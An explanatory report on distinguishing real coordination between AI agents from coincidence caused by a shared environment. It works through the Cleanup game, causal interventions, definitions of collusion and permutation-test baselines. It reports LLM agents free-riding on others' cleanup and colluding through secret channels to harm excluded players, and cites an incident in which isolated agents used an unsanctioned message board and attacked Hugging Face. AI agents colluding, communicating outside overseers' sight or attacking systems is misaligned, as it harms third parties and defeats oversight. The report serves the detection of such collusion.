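# How to tell real coordination between AI agents from coincidence produced by their environment

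## Coordination, coincidence and the Cleanup game

AI agents that share an environment often act in ways that fit together, but this alone doesn't show whether they are working together. In Cleanup, a simple video game that researchers built to study cooperation between learning programs, several agents pick apples in an orchard, and from time to time one of them has to stop and clean a river. If two agents keep going to the river at the same time, they may be cooperating, or each may be going whenever the river looks dirty, without taking any notice of the other. A recording of their movements could look much the same in either case.

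In this report, coordination means actions that fit together because at least one agent's behaviour depends on another's, either during the run or through earlier training. If the actions fit together only because the agents react separately to the same surroundings or get in each other's way, the match is an environment-induced coincidence. Collusion is coordination by some agents towards a goal that harms others or defeats the system's intended purpose.

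### The rules of the game and its later versions

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Cleanup, a game for five agents on a grid with an orchard and, some distance away, a body of water (an aquifer in the original paper, a river in most later ones). Each apple gives a reward of 1 only to the agent that eats it. At every time step, new waste appears in the water with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of the water. Apples grow back more slowly as waste builds up, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that level, so agents have no apples to eat until one of them cleans. Agents have to leave the apples to clean the water with a beam, and cleaning earns them no reward. An agent can also use a second beam to fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from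 the target's.

These rules create a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Hughes and colleagues define this exactly, using R_c(n) for the average payoff of cooperators when n of the N agents cooperate, and R_d(n) for the average payoff of defectors. Universal cooperation must pay better than universal defection, R_c(N) > R_d(0), and better than cooperating while others take advantage. Defecting must also pay better than cooperating, R_d(i) > R_c(i), either when the number of cooperators i is small ("fear") or when it is large ("greed"). To check that Cleanup qualifies, they took the cleaning beam away from some agents, gave the others a small group reward so that they would clean, and compared the payoffs.

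*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which used a much faster reimplementation of Cleanup, found that agents in the game have an incentive to defect out of greed. Apples need at least three cooperating agents to keep the river clean, but once enough others are doing so, an agent does better by staying in the orchard. Agents trained only on their own apples ended with a return of zero. When training counted another agent's apple at half the value of one's own, the average return rose to about 1,780, compared with about 970 when agents shared all rewards equally.

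Hughes and colleagues got agents to clean by penalising each one for earning more than the others, a crude model of guilt. In groups of five such agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. So two agents regularly visiting the river is roughly what a successful group looked like in the original experiments. We cannot tell from the totals of apples eaten and waste removed whether those two were responding to each other or only to the waste.

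The game became more widely known through Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) used in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* to test how trained agents fare with unfamiliar partners. It is still in regular use, though the rules vary. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the game to study fairness and rewards agents only for apples, as usual. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) has ten agents play. One variant in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) has a cleaning beam that fails half the time. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where language models write the agents' policies, firing the cleaning beam reduces an agent's reward by 1. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, instead gave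 agents a reward of 0.01 for cleaning, because without it they took far longer to learn to clean.

These differences affect what we can infer from an agent's visit to the river. An agent that loses a reward of 1 by cleaning makes a sacrifice, at least in the short run, while one that gains 0.01 has a small reason to go there whatever the other agents do.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested current language models in an extended version of Cleanup. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, which had to find out by trial which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. The agents could not send messages and saw one another only at close range. To measure how widely a team shared the work, the researchers computed 1/Σs_i², where s_i is agent i's share of all the waste cleared. The result is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if a single agent does all the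 cleaning. This number fell over five trials on the same map for nearly every model.

A fall of that kind is as consistent with a sensible division of labour as with free-riding, so they also looked at the total amount of cleaning. Total cleaning and returns both stayed high for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, but four other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less. The agents' notes suggest that some of this was a response to the others; one agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." That is a useful lead, but the reason an agent writes down may not be what drives its behaviour. Testing this would require a run in which the other agents stop cleaning, to see how the agent that wrote the note responds.

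### Markov games and causes

Researchers describe Cleanup as a partially observable Markov game. The state of the game at each step is the positions of the agents, the apples and the waste. Each agent observes only part of the state, which in the original game is a 15-by-15 window around itself. It then chooses an action using its policy, a rule that usually gives each possible action a probability based on what the agent observes. The next state depends on chance and on the current state and actions of all the agents, but not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means. Each agent receives its own reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

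All agents in this set-up act at once, each from its own observation, so neither agent at the river can react to what the other does in the same step. Anything that makes their actions match must have reached them earlier, through the state (which may include a view of each other) or through the training that shaped their policies. Leibo and colleagues built Melting Pot on the fact that "one agent's behavior constitutes (part of) another agent's environment". This also makes it hard to separate a partner's influence from that of the surroundings.

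To separate coordination from coincidence, we need the concept of a confounder, from the study of causes. A confounder affects two variables and so makes them correlated even though neither affects the other. *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius, 2021) uses the textbook example of a hidden gene that would make people both want to smoke and develop cancer. In Cleanup, a dirty river could be a confounder.

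In an intervention, the experimenter sets a variable directly, overriding whatever normally determines it, and observes what changes. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular run if one thing had been different and everything else, including chance, had been the same. Grimbly and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in ranking observation, intervention and counterfactuals, from lowest to highest, as seeing, doing and imagining. Data from a lower level are generally not enough to answer questions at a higher one.

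### A shared signal, worked through

In a simplified version of the game, a signal that is on half the time replaces the river's state. Agents A and B each go to the river with probability 0.9 when the signal is on and 0.1 when it is off. Given the signal, each agent chooses independently, and neither observes the other.

When the signal is on, both go with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both stay with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. When it is off, these two probabilities swap. Averaging over the signal gives the following table.

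| | B goes | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| A stays | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The agents match 82% of the time, compared with 50% for two agents tossing separate fair coins. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Without knowledge of A's action, B is equally likely to take either action, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Once A's action is known, B does the same with probability 0.82, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18, or about 0.68 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.32 bits.

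When the signal is on, B goes 90% of the time whether A goes or stays, so A's action gives no further information about B's. When the signal is off, B goes 10% of the time, again regardless of what A does. The mutual information given the signal is therefore zero. The agents still match 82% of the time in each half of the data, so agents can match often even when their actions are independent.

This check works only if the observer recorded the signal. An observer who didn't can instead intervene by forcing A to go to the river or to stay, whatever the signal. B goes half the time in either case. In the undisturbed data, B went 82% of the time when A did and 18% when A did not, a gap that came entirely from the signal.

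In a second pair, A tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go, and B sees the result and does the same as A with probability 0.82. This pair produces exactly the same table as the first, so no statistic computed from the two agents' actions alone can tell the pairs apart, however much data there is. Forcing A's action does tell them apart, because in the second pair B then goes with probability 0.82 if A is made to go and 0.18 if A is made to stay.

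Answering the counterfactual question requires even more knowledge. The question is what B would have done if A had stayed, at a particular moment when both agents went. In the pair with the signal, B would certainly have gone anyway, because A's action doesn't affect B's. In the copying pair, the probability that B would have stayed is between 78% and 100%. The exact figure depends on how B's randomness works, for instance on whether B sometimes goes regardless of A or sometimes does the opposite of A, and even a perfect experiment on A's action can't determine that.

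The signal in that example came from outside, but agents in Cleanup change the river they react to. If A cleans, B later sees less waste and may stay in the orchard, even if B's policy makes no use of A's position or actions. Forcing A's action would then change B's behaviour through the water. The same experiment can also show no effect between agents that learned matching habits together and now ignore each other, so anyone claiming coordination has to specify which kind they mean. Agents also sometimes affect each other by accident, as two of Grupen's did when they collided.

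The pattern in the worked example also occurs in trained systems. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) assigned twelve small neural networks to three groups and trained each network separately to imitate its group's fixed function. The networks exchanged no messages and shared no parameters, and no network's training depended on what another did. Networks in the same group still agreed 98.4% of the time on the same input, and two standard clustering methods applied to their behaviour returned three coalitions.

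Measuring mutual information between the networks' internal states did not help while all the networks received the same inputs, because the three groups still appeared. The groups disappeared when each network received its own random inputs, which showed that the shared inputs had produced them. The researchers could make this change because they controlled the inputs, but an outside observer of a running system usually does not control them.

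Finding a pattern that a shared environment could have produced does not prove that the environment produced it. *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (2026) proves that parts of a system can come to carry overlapping information through a common environment without interacting. The paper adds that such overlap is compatible with a common environmental drive but does not establish one.

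### What the errors cost

A false report of collusion may lead someone to shut down a working system, or to accuse a firm whose pricing software raised prices on the same day as a rival's because both firms' costs had risen. In the experiment by Berg and colleagues, anyone relying on behavioural clustering would have raised an alarm over twelve networks with no connection between them.

Reporting cooperation where there is none does harm when conditions change. If the two agents in the worked example receive separate signals, their rate of matching drops from 82% to 50%, while the copying pair matches as often as before. Good group results can also mislead. When Guo and colleagues put five different language models into one game of their extended Cleanup, the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the Claude Opus 5.5 team. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of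 the mixed team's cleaning, which greatly reduced its own return, and two of the other models almost stopped cleaning. An observer who looked only at the harvest might well have praised the teamwork.

Coordination can also go unnoticed. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) points out that agents may coordinate by reacting to each other's changes to their surroundings, even when their moves look unrelated. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) produced a clear case with language models in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a storage space that the prompt presented as the agent's own. Two of the agents formed a pair in which each could solve its task only with a number the other had worked out, and no prompt mentioned that other agents existed. When all four in fact shared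 one storage space, both agents in the pair reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. With private storage and everything else the same, they never did.

Someone who read only the prompts would have had no reason to look for coordination there. But counting how often one agent read another's entry would have overstated how much the agents coordinated. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their results under the same name, so one read the other's number, judged it incorrect and submitted its own.

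Failing to notice coordination between agents can cause serious harm outside the laboratory. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and some 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on July 19.

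## Stating the claim before testing it

"The agents coordinated" can mean several things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. Two agents that seem to take turns at the river in Cleanup might be watching each other, or one might be stuck behind the other on a narrow path. Each possibility would need a different experiment to detect it, so an investigator has to settle on a claim before choosing a test.

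The table lists six claims, roughly ordered by how much they assume about the relation between the agents. A claim that assumes more does not always imply the ones that assume less, because agents can have a trained-in convention without adjusting to each other during the run.

| Claim | Example in Cleanup | Observation that would refute it | Weakest evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
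| Separate reactions to a common cause | A and B both go to the river whenever it looks dirty. | Forcing A's actions changes B's choices while the water stays the same. | Given the state of the water, A's choice carries no further information about B's. |
| Physical interference | A stands in the only gap that leads to the river, so B stays in the orchard. | The pattern persists when agents can pass through each other. | The pattern disappears when agents can pass through each other, though they still attempt the same moves. |
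| One agent exploiting another's habits | A cleans at regular intervals, and B waits where apples will grow afterwards. | A's routine changes and B keeps its old timing, even with a chance to learn the new one. | After the experimenter shifts A's routine, B shifts its waiting to match, before any apples appear. |
| Mutual adjustment | A leaves the river when B arrives, and B does the same for A. | Forcing one of the agents has no effect on the other's choices. | Forcing A changes B's choices and forcing B changes A's, while the water stays the same. |
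| Trained-in convention | A always cleans and B always harvests, because they learned side by side. | Agents from separate training runs fit together equally well. | A and B do better together than with equally skilled partners they never trained with. |
| Agreement on a shared aim | A and B agree in messages to keep the waste below a limit and to share the cleaning. | The agents behave the same when their messages never arrive. | One agent proposes a plan, the other accepts, and both keep to it when self-interest points elsewhere. |

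By the earlier definition of coordination, the first two rows are coincidence and the other four are coordination. Exploitation counts as coordination if the actions fit together, even though only the exploiting agent depends on the other and the exploited agent may lose by it. In OpenSocialJax, the agent that wrote of relying on others' cleanup while it harvested was describing something like this, and its note gives no reason to think the others were adjusting to it.

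Forcing an action during the run can't distinguish a common cause from a convention learned in training. Testing for a convention therefore requires examining how the agents came to behave as they do, so it involves pairing agents that were trained separately.

### Running for shelter

In "Collective Intentions and Actions" (1990), the philosopher John Searle gave a well-known example of how little people's movements alone can tell us about whether they are acting together. People sitting in a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each intends only to reach the shelter and would run there even if no one else did. In a second case, people make the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet whose choreography brings them to the shelter. These dancers intend to perform the ballet together, and each one's run is part of that performance.

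Searle argued that the difference is a "we-intention", an intention of the form "we are doing this", and that no set of individual intentions and beliefs about other people adds up to one. In one of his examples, business-school graduates all believe that they will help humanity most by pursuing their own interests, and each knows that the others have the same plan. They are not cooperating, but they would be if they had made a pact on graduation day to follow that plan.

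The people in the rain are reacting separately to a common cause. The dancers could fit more than one row of the table. If they watch each other, they are adjusting mutually. If each only counts the beats, stopping one dancer would not change what the others do, just as tripping one runner in the rain would not stop the rest. The dancers' movements would still fit together because they had rehearsed together, which is the human counterpart of a trained-in convention.

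David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), defined a convention as a regularity in a recurring situation that people follow, expect one another to follow, and prefer to follow on condition that the others do. All of this must be common knowledge, and some other regularity must have been possible. The definition requires neither a we-intention nor a pact. The runners don't meet it because each wants to be dry whatever the others do. The dancers do face the kind of problem Lewis had in mind, since each wants to be at the spot only if the others will be there, but a single performance would not make a convention.

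Michael Bratman's "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992) set a higher standard. Each participant must intend that they do the activity together, through compatible plans, and must respond to the others' intentions and actions. Each must also be ready to help another who gets into difficulty. Dancers who count beats and would step over a fallen colleague don't meet this standard, though Searle could still credit them with a we-intention.

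We can't infer an agent's intentions and expectations from its moves in Cleanup, but the readiness to help that Bratman describes comes closest to being testable. Suppose A gets stuck on its way to the river and B goes there to clean. B might have responded only to the dirt, so it would be more informative if B set off as soon as it saw A stuck, while the water was still clean. Even then, B might be acting only because it foresees a shortage of apples for itself.

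### Traces, signals and copies

An ant that finds food lays a chemical trail on its way home, and other ants follow the trail and add to it. The ants don't need to meet. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who studied how termites build, coined the word "stigmergy" in 1959 for coordination through traces left in the environment. Although each ant reacts only to its surroundings, as in a coincidence, this is coordination by the definition given earlier because the trail exists only because of other ants. Few people, though, would credit ants with the expectations that Lewis required or the intentions that Bratman and Searle required.

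Water that A has cleaned is a trace of this kind, and the tests in the table that hold the water fixed would miss its effect on B. To find it, the experimenter can stop A from cleaning, let the waste build up and see whether B takes over. In another run, the experimenter removes the waste instead of A. If B behaves as it did when A was cleaning, B is responding only to the water. The accurate finding would be that B adjusted to A's cleaning through the state of the water, which is much less than most readers would understand by "A and B worked together".

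The case is harder when there is a public signal. Suppose A and B each choose whether to clean or harvest without seeing the other's choice, and earn the following payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B cleans | B harvests |
|---|---|---|
| A cleans | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |
| A harvests | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

A light is on half the time, and both agents can see it. A cleans when it is on and harvests when it is off, and B does the reverse. When the light is on, A knows that B will harvest, so A earns 2 by cleaning and would earn 0 by harvesting. When it is off, A knows that B will clean, so A earns 6 by harvesting and would earn 4 by cleaning. The same holds for B, so neither can gain by ignoring the light.

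The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this idea, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. In general, a device picks a combination of actions a with probability μ(a) and tells each agent only its own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every action aᵢ that the device may recommend to it and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff, a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions and the sum runs over all of these. With the light, each agent earns 4 on average. If they instead chose independently, the only equilibrium that treats them alike would have each cleaning half the time, for an average of 3.

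During a run, this pair passes every test for separate reactions. Once the state of the light is known, A's choice doesn't help predict B's, and forcing A to harvest doesn't change what B does. Yet each agent has reason to follow the light only because the other does. The agents could equally well have swapped the meanings of on and off, and Lewis would call this a convention if they expected each other to follow the light and the rest of his definition held. Neither Bratman nor Searle would find a joint intention in it, since both agents may be entirely selfish.

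Whether the agents' use of the light counts as coordination under the definition used so far depends on how it came about. If the agents learned to use the light together, they have a convention produced by training. If two programmers who had never heard of each other wrote the two rules, the fit between the rules is a coincidence. Aumann's players differ from both because they choose to follow the signal, expecting the others to do the same. Their dependence on one another is in their choice of policy, and revealing it takes a different kind of intervention.

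Copies of one model can also act alike without any contact, because they share weights, the learned numbers that determine a network's output. Two copies that see the same dirty river have the same probability of going to clean it. The shared weights are a common cause that predates the run. The resemblance is a coincidence if the model never learned alongside other agents. But if its developers trained it in games against copies of itself, each copy's behaviour helped shape the weights that all of them now use, and those weights may contain a convention. Swapping one copy for a different model would not show which case applies, because the match could weaken in both.

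The distinction between coordination and coincidence is less clear if a copy reasons that the others are running the same model and will therefore probably do whatever it does. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in the 1980s. The copy's choice then depends on what it believes about the others, but not on anything they actually do. One could test for this by telling the copy that its partners are different models and seeing whether its choice changes.

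### What collusion adds

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) write in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that collusion is usually thought to have three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together for mutual benefit, and a benefit that comes at someone else's expense. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, kept only the last part in their definition for learning agents. They reasoned that the harm is the same with or without secrecy, and they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

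The definition compares two joint policies, π and π′, each of which specifies a policy for every agent in the game. Let Uⁱ(π) be the total reward that agent i can expect under π. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π, for a group C of at least two colluders and a separate, non-empty group V of victims, if

- Uʲ(π′) > Uʲ(π) for every colluder j in C, and
- Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π) for every victim i in V.

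It is strongly collusive if both π and π′ are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

This definition of collusion requires the colluders to gain and others to lose, so B can copy A's every move without meeting it. But the definition does not require the colluders to influence each other. Suppose that three agents each collect five apples per game. Two developers who don't know of each other then fix faults that had slowed A and B down, after which A and B collect seven apples each and the third agent collects one. The new joint policy is weakly collusive relative to the old one, although A and B ignore each other. An accusation of collusion in the ordinary sense would also need evidence that A's behaviour and B's are connected.

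Showing that a group caused a harm does not show that its members coordinated. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) prove for a class of causal models that a group's choices can count as a cause of an outcome only if the group could have prevented it while the other agents acted as the model predicts. Suppose apples grow only if two agents clean a river, and the only two available agents stay away. The pair caused the apples to fail, since together they could have prevented it and neither could have alone. They may still have stayed away for unrelated reasons.

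The verdict also depends on the choice of π, because the same behaviour can count as collusion against one baseline but not another. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a Nash equilibrium as the baseline. Colluding agents earn more, and a third party ends up worse off, than at that equilibrium. The paper links such outcomes to policies that punish any agent for departing from the collusive path. Punishment is useful evidence because an agent that punishes must be responding to what another has done. Many games have several Nash equilibria, however, so someone still has to choose one. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead measures collusion by regret, the amount by which the agents fall short of a cooperative benchmark.

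*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applied the definition of weak collusion to a text version of Cleanup. Four language-model agents played, and any of them could freeze a neighbour for five steps. Two of the four gained either a private message channel or a secret strategic hint. The study did not test for strong collusion because language models do not necessarily play Nash equilibria.

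With the private channel, the average score of the two excluded agents fell from 5.54 to 0.32, and with the hint it fell from 6.19 to 0.06. The allies did not clearly gain. Their average fell from 6.79 to 5.87 with the channel and rose from 6.35 to 6.61 with the hint, but neither change was statistically significant. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the allies benefited, because their cumulative scores rose above those of the same players in runs without the tools.

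So the victims were clearly harmed, but the definition also requires every colluder to gain, and that holds on only one of the two comparisons. In the study's second game, a bluffing card game called Liar's Bar, the gain was clearer than the harm. With the private channel, the allies' average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while the other players' fell only from 3.89 to 3.06.

Rose and colleagues argue that the definition brings intention back in because it assumes that each agent has a known utility, and language models may have no coherent preferences. This is less of a problem in a game with a score, where U can be the expected score, as it was for Zeng and Rudzicz. It matters more in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which left none of the agents worse off and harmed a company that was not one of the players. Rose and colleagues also object that agents can change roles during a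 game and that the definition omits communication. They would call behavior without communication only coordination or cooperation.

Rose and colleagues define collusion by three conditions. The members of a group must have communicated, they must take actions that an outside party regards as harmful, and they would not have taken those actions without some piece of that communication. Investigators often can't rerun a system to check the third condition, so in practice Rose and colleagues replace it with a correlation between communication and harm. This weakens the definition considerably in a game like Cleanup, because they count observing another agent's past actions as communication, and agents that can see each other are therefore communicating nearly all the time. Two agents that neglected the river for separate reasons could easily qualify as colluding.

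### Interventions that the agents know about

In the example with the light, forcing A's action had no effect on B, even though B had reason to follow the light only because A did. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework that can represent this kind of dependence. It starts from the multi-agent influence diagram, a graph with a node for each chance event, decision and payoff. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In the example, arrows run from the light to both decisions, and from both decisions to both payoffs. No arrow connects the decisions, because neither agent sees the other's choice.

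In a causal game, the arrows also represent causes, so an experimenter can use the graph to work out the effect of an intervention. To intervene, they set the value of a node and remove the arrows leading into it. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives an example in which a state tries to deter an attacker. The state is strong or weak with equal probability and sends an explicit warning only when it is strong. The attacker attacks only when the state is weak, whatever the message. The state's payoff is 1 if it is not attacked and −1 if it is attacked while weak.

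Left to itself, the state sends explicit warnings only when it is strong, and its expected payoff when it sends one is 1. If its allies force it to send them in all circumstances, it is still attacked when it is weak, and its expected payoff is 0. Strength is a confounder, like the dirty river in Cleanup.

Hammond and colleagues then add a second layer to the graph, giving every node an extra parent that represents the rule behind it. For a decision, that rule is the agent's policy. Arrows between these rules show what each agent takes into account when it chooses a policy. In the example with the light, arrows run in both directions between A's policy and B's, because the best policy for each depends on the other's. There would be no such arrows if both agents would go to the river on seeing the light whatever anyone else did.

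This makes it possible to separate two kinds of intervention. A post-policy intervention comes after the agents have settled on their policies, so they cannot adapt their policies to it. Suppose the experimenter forces A to harvest every time. B still cleans when the light is off and harvests when it is on, earning 2 when it cleans and 0 when it harvests, an average of 1. A pre-policy intervention comes before the agents choose their policies, so they can take it into account. If B knows that A will always harvest, its best policy is to clean every time, which earns it 2. The same change to A's behaviour therefore makes B clean more often, always instead of half the time, only if the intervention is pre-policy.

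With trained agents, an experimenter can approximate a post-policy intervention by freezing the networks and overriding one agent's actions. For a pre-policy intervention, the experimenter retrains the other agents with the change in place. The distinction is less clear for language models, because they can adjust their behaviour within a run when they read about or notice a change, even though their weights stay fixed.

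*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extended the theory to cover interventions that only some agents know about. An experimenter could tell B, but not a third agent C, that A will always harvest. If C then changed its behaviour during the run, it would have to be reacting to what A or B did, or to the effects on the river.

Predicting the result of a pre-policy intervention requires an assumption about how agents choose their policies, for instance that each plays its best response to the others. Even then, a game may have several equilibria, so Hammond and colleagues ask whether a result holds in all of them. Retraining real agents avoids the assumption, but the result can be hard to interpret. Almost any agent B that learns in Cleanup will behave differently if its partner A never cleans, because there will be fewer apples. This change shows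 that B can adapt to A's policy, but B may have learned its original behaviour without adapting to A.

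## Comparing behaviour with a baseline that contains no coordination

An investigator who has only records of what agents did can't force an action or retrain a partner, so the usual first test is to compare the records with a no-coordination baseline. This is data in which the links between agents are broken and everything else is preserved as far as possible. If the agents' actions fit together no better in the real records than in the baseline, the comparison gives no reason to suspect coordination. If they fit together much better, something missing from the baseline must be responsible, but it need not be coordination. The easiest way to make a baseline is to shuffle the records.

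### A permutation test by hand

Suppose A and B played five separate games of Cleanup on the same map, and someone counted each agent's trips to the river.

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's trips | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B's trips | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B seems to clean more when A cleans less. We can measure this by multiplying the two counts for each game and adding the products, which gives 5 + 8 + 9 + 4 + 10 = 36. The total is low when one agent makes many trips in the games where the other makes few.

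If nothing links the agents within a game, all 120 ways of pairing A's counts with B's are equally likely. One pairing gives the lowest possible total, 35, and four, including the real one, give 36. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the real one if there is no link. Here, 5 of the 120 pairings have a total of 36 or lower, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.042. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

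Longer records allow too many arrangements to list, so the investigator draws m shuffles at random and counts the number b that do at least as well as the real data. The p-value is then

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Adding 1 counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements. Many programs leave it out and report b/m, which can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that with 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect.

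The 0.042 in the example is evidence of a link between A and B within a game, but the link may come from the water they share. Waste that A leaves is there for B to clean, whether or not B pays attention to A.

### What each shuffle breaks

The two agents that followed a shared signal in the earlier example would match on about 82 of 100 steps. Shuffling all of B's steps reduces this to about 50, give or take 5, so probably none of 999 shuffles would reach 82. The p-value would then be 0.001, which would look like strong evidence of coordination even though the agents ignore each other.

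This apparent coordination arose because the shuffle broke B's link with the signal as well as any link between B and A. An investigator who recorded the signal can avoid the mistake by shuffling B's steps from when the signal was on separately from those when it was off. The shuffled records then also match about 82 times, and the apparent coordination disappears.

Every kind of shuffle can go wrong in a similar way.

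| Shuffle | What it breaks | What it keeps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the agents' identities at each step | Lasting differences between agents | The set of actions at each step | Two agents with fixed, unrelated habits look like a team with roles. |
| Shifting one agent's record in time | The match in timing between agents | The order of that agent's own actions | The shift also separates the agent from the conditions it was reacting to. |
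| Pairing agents from different runs | Any response to a partner in the same run | Each agent's full record, including habits from training | Agents that faced the same conditions in a run seem linked, while a trained-in convention goes unnoticed. |
| Reordering day-long pieces of each agent's path | The match in timing from day to day | Where each agent goes and how it moves within a day | Agents whose territory changes over time seem to seek or avoid each other. |

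Shuffling single steps is also a problem because an agent's behaviour at one step usually resembles its behaviour at the step before. If each agent moves between the river and the orchard only every 50 steps or so, a record of 500 steps contains about ten separate decisions, and two such records can easily match by luck. Shuffling step by step turns each record into hundreds of separate decisions, which rarely match so well, so the lucky match can look like coordination. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) applied ordinary shuffles to unrelated random walks to measure how badly the test fails. For tests on a single series, *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) found that the rate of false alarms can be "shockingly different from the nominal level", even with unlimited data.

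Shifting a whole record in time avoids this because it keeps the record's internal order. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes it as a permutation test that allows only some permutations. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) gives a conservative version that compares the real alignment with shifts of up to N steps in either direction. The test reports a link at significance level α only if the value for the real alignment ranks in the top α(N + 1). With N = 99 and α = 0.05, that value has to be among the top 5 of 199.

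The shift test assumes that the records are stationary, meaning that their statistical properties don't change over time. Records from a game of Cleanup that starts with a dirty river and no apples don't meet this assumption, at least early in the game, and neither do records from agents that are still learning.

### Lizards and vultures

Ecologists have the same problem when they track animals. Two animals may meet because they seek each other's company or because both want the same food. Spiegel, Leu and colleagues (2016), in *Socially interacting or indifferent neighbours?*, proposed cutting each animal's path into pieces, such as whole days, and shuffling the order of the pieces. The resulting baseline keeps where each animal goes and changes only when it goes there. To allow for slow changes in the surroundings, they also tried shuffling days only within a window, such as a week, and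 varied the window's length. They used the method on sleepy lizards fitted with GPS trackers.

Shuffling the days in an animal's path can make the animal end one day in one place and start the next somewhere else. To avoid these jumps, Gahm, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *A wrap-around movement path randomization method to distinguish social and spatial drivers*, shifted each whole path by some number of days and moved the part that ran off the end back to the start. They tested both shuffling and shifting on simulated animals, 30 at a time over 50 days. Some animals were attracted to their neighbours and others were indifferent.

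Both methods detected attraction where it existed and found none among indifferent animals with fixed home ranges. But when the home ranges of indifferent animals moved steadily in one direction, both methods falsely detected attraction, except with the shortest shifts. These animals had started close together and spread out. Shifting their paths in time paired one animal's early positions with another's late ones, which reduced the number of meetings in the baseline and made the real number look high.

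Gahm and colleagues studied 75 griffon vultures in the Negev desert. Every bird met others in flight more often than in the baseline, even when the birds' tracks were shifted by at most one day, and the researchers concluded that the birds were attracted to one another. They also warn that a carcass may draw vultures for only a few days, so a long shift separates the birds from the carcass as well as from each other. If a resource changes every three to five days, they suggest shifting the tracks by one or two days.

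A short shift works when meetings are brief and the surroundings change slowly. In Cleanup, new waste can appear at every step and an agent can remove it within a few steps, so the river changes about as fast as one agent could respond to another. There may therefore be no shift that breaks the agents' responses to each other but preserves their responses to the river.

### Ten agents guess a number

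*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025, revised 2026) contains the most detailed use of shuffles on language-model agents. Ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, each propose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the sum was too high or too low. The agents can't send messages or see one another's guesses, and they don't know the group's size.

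Identical agents often fail at this game. Riedl gives the example of ten agents with a target of 55. If all guess 5, the sum is 50, and if all guess 6, it is 60, so the group alternates between too low and too high. The group can only succeed if some agents guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt told agents to guess the midpoint of the range left open by the feedback. The persona prompt added a description of a fictional person, different for each agent. The third prompt kept the persona and asked agents to think about what others might guess and adjust their guess to complement the group.

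The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. To find out whether the groups nevertheless worked in different ways, Riedl looked for information that agents carried together but not separately.

### Synergy

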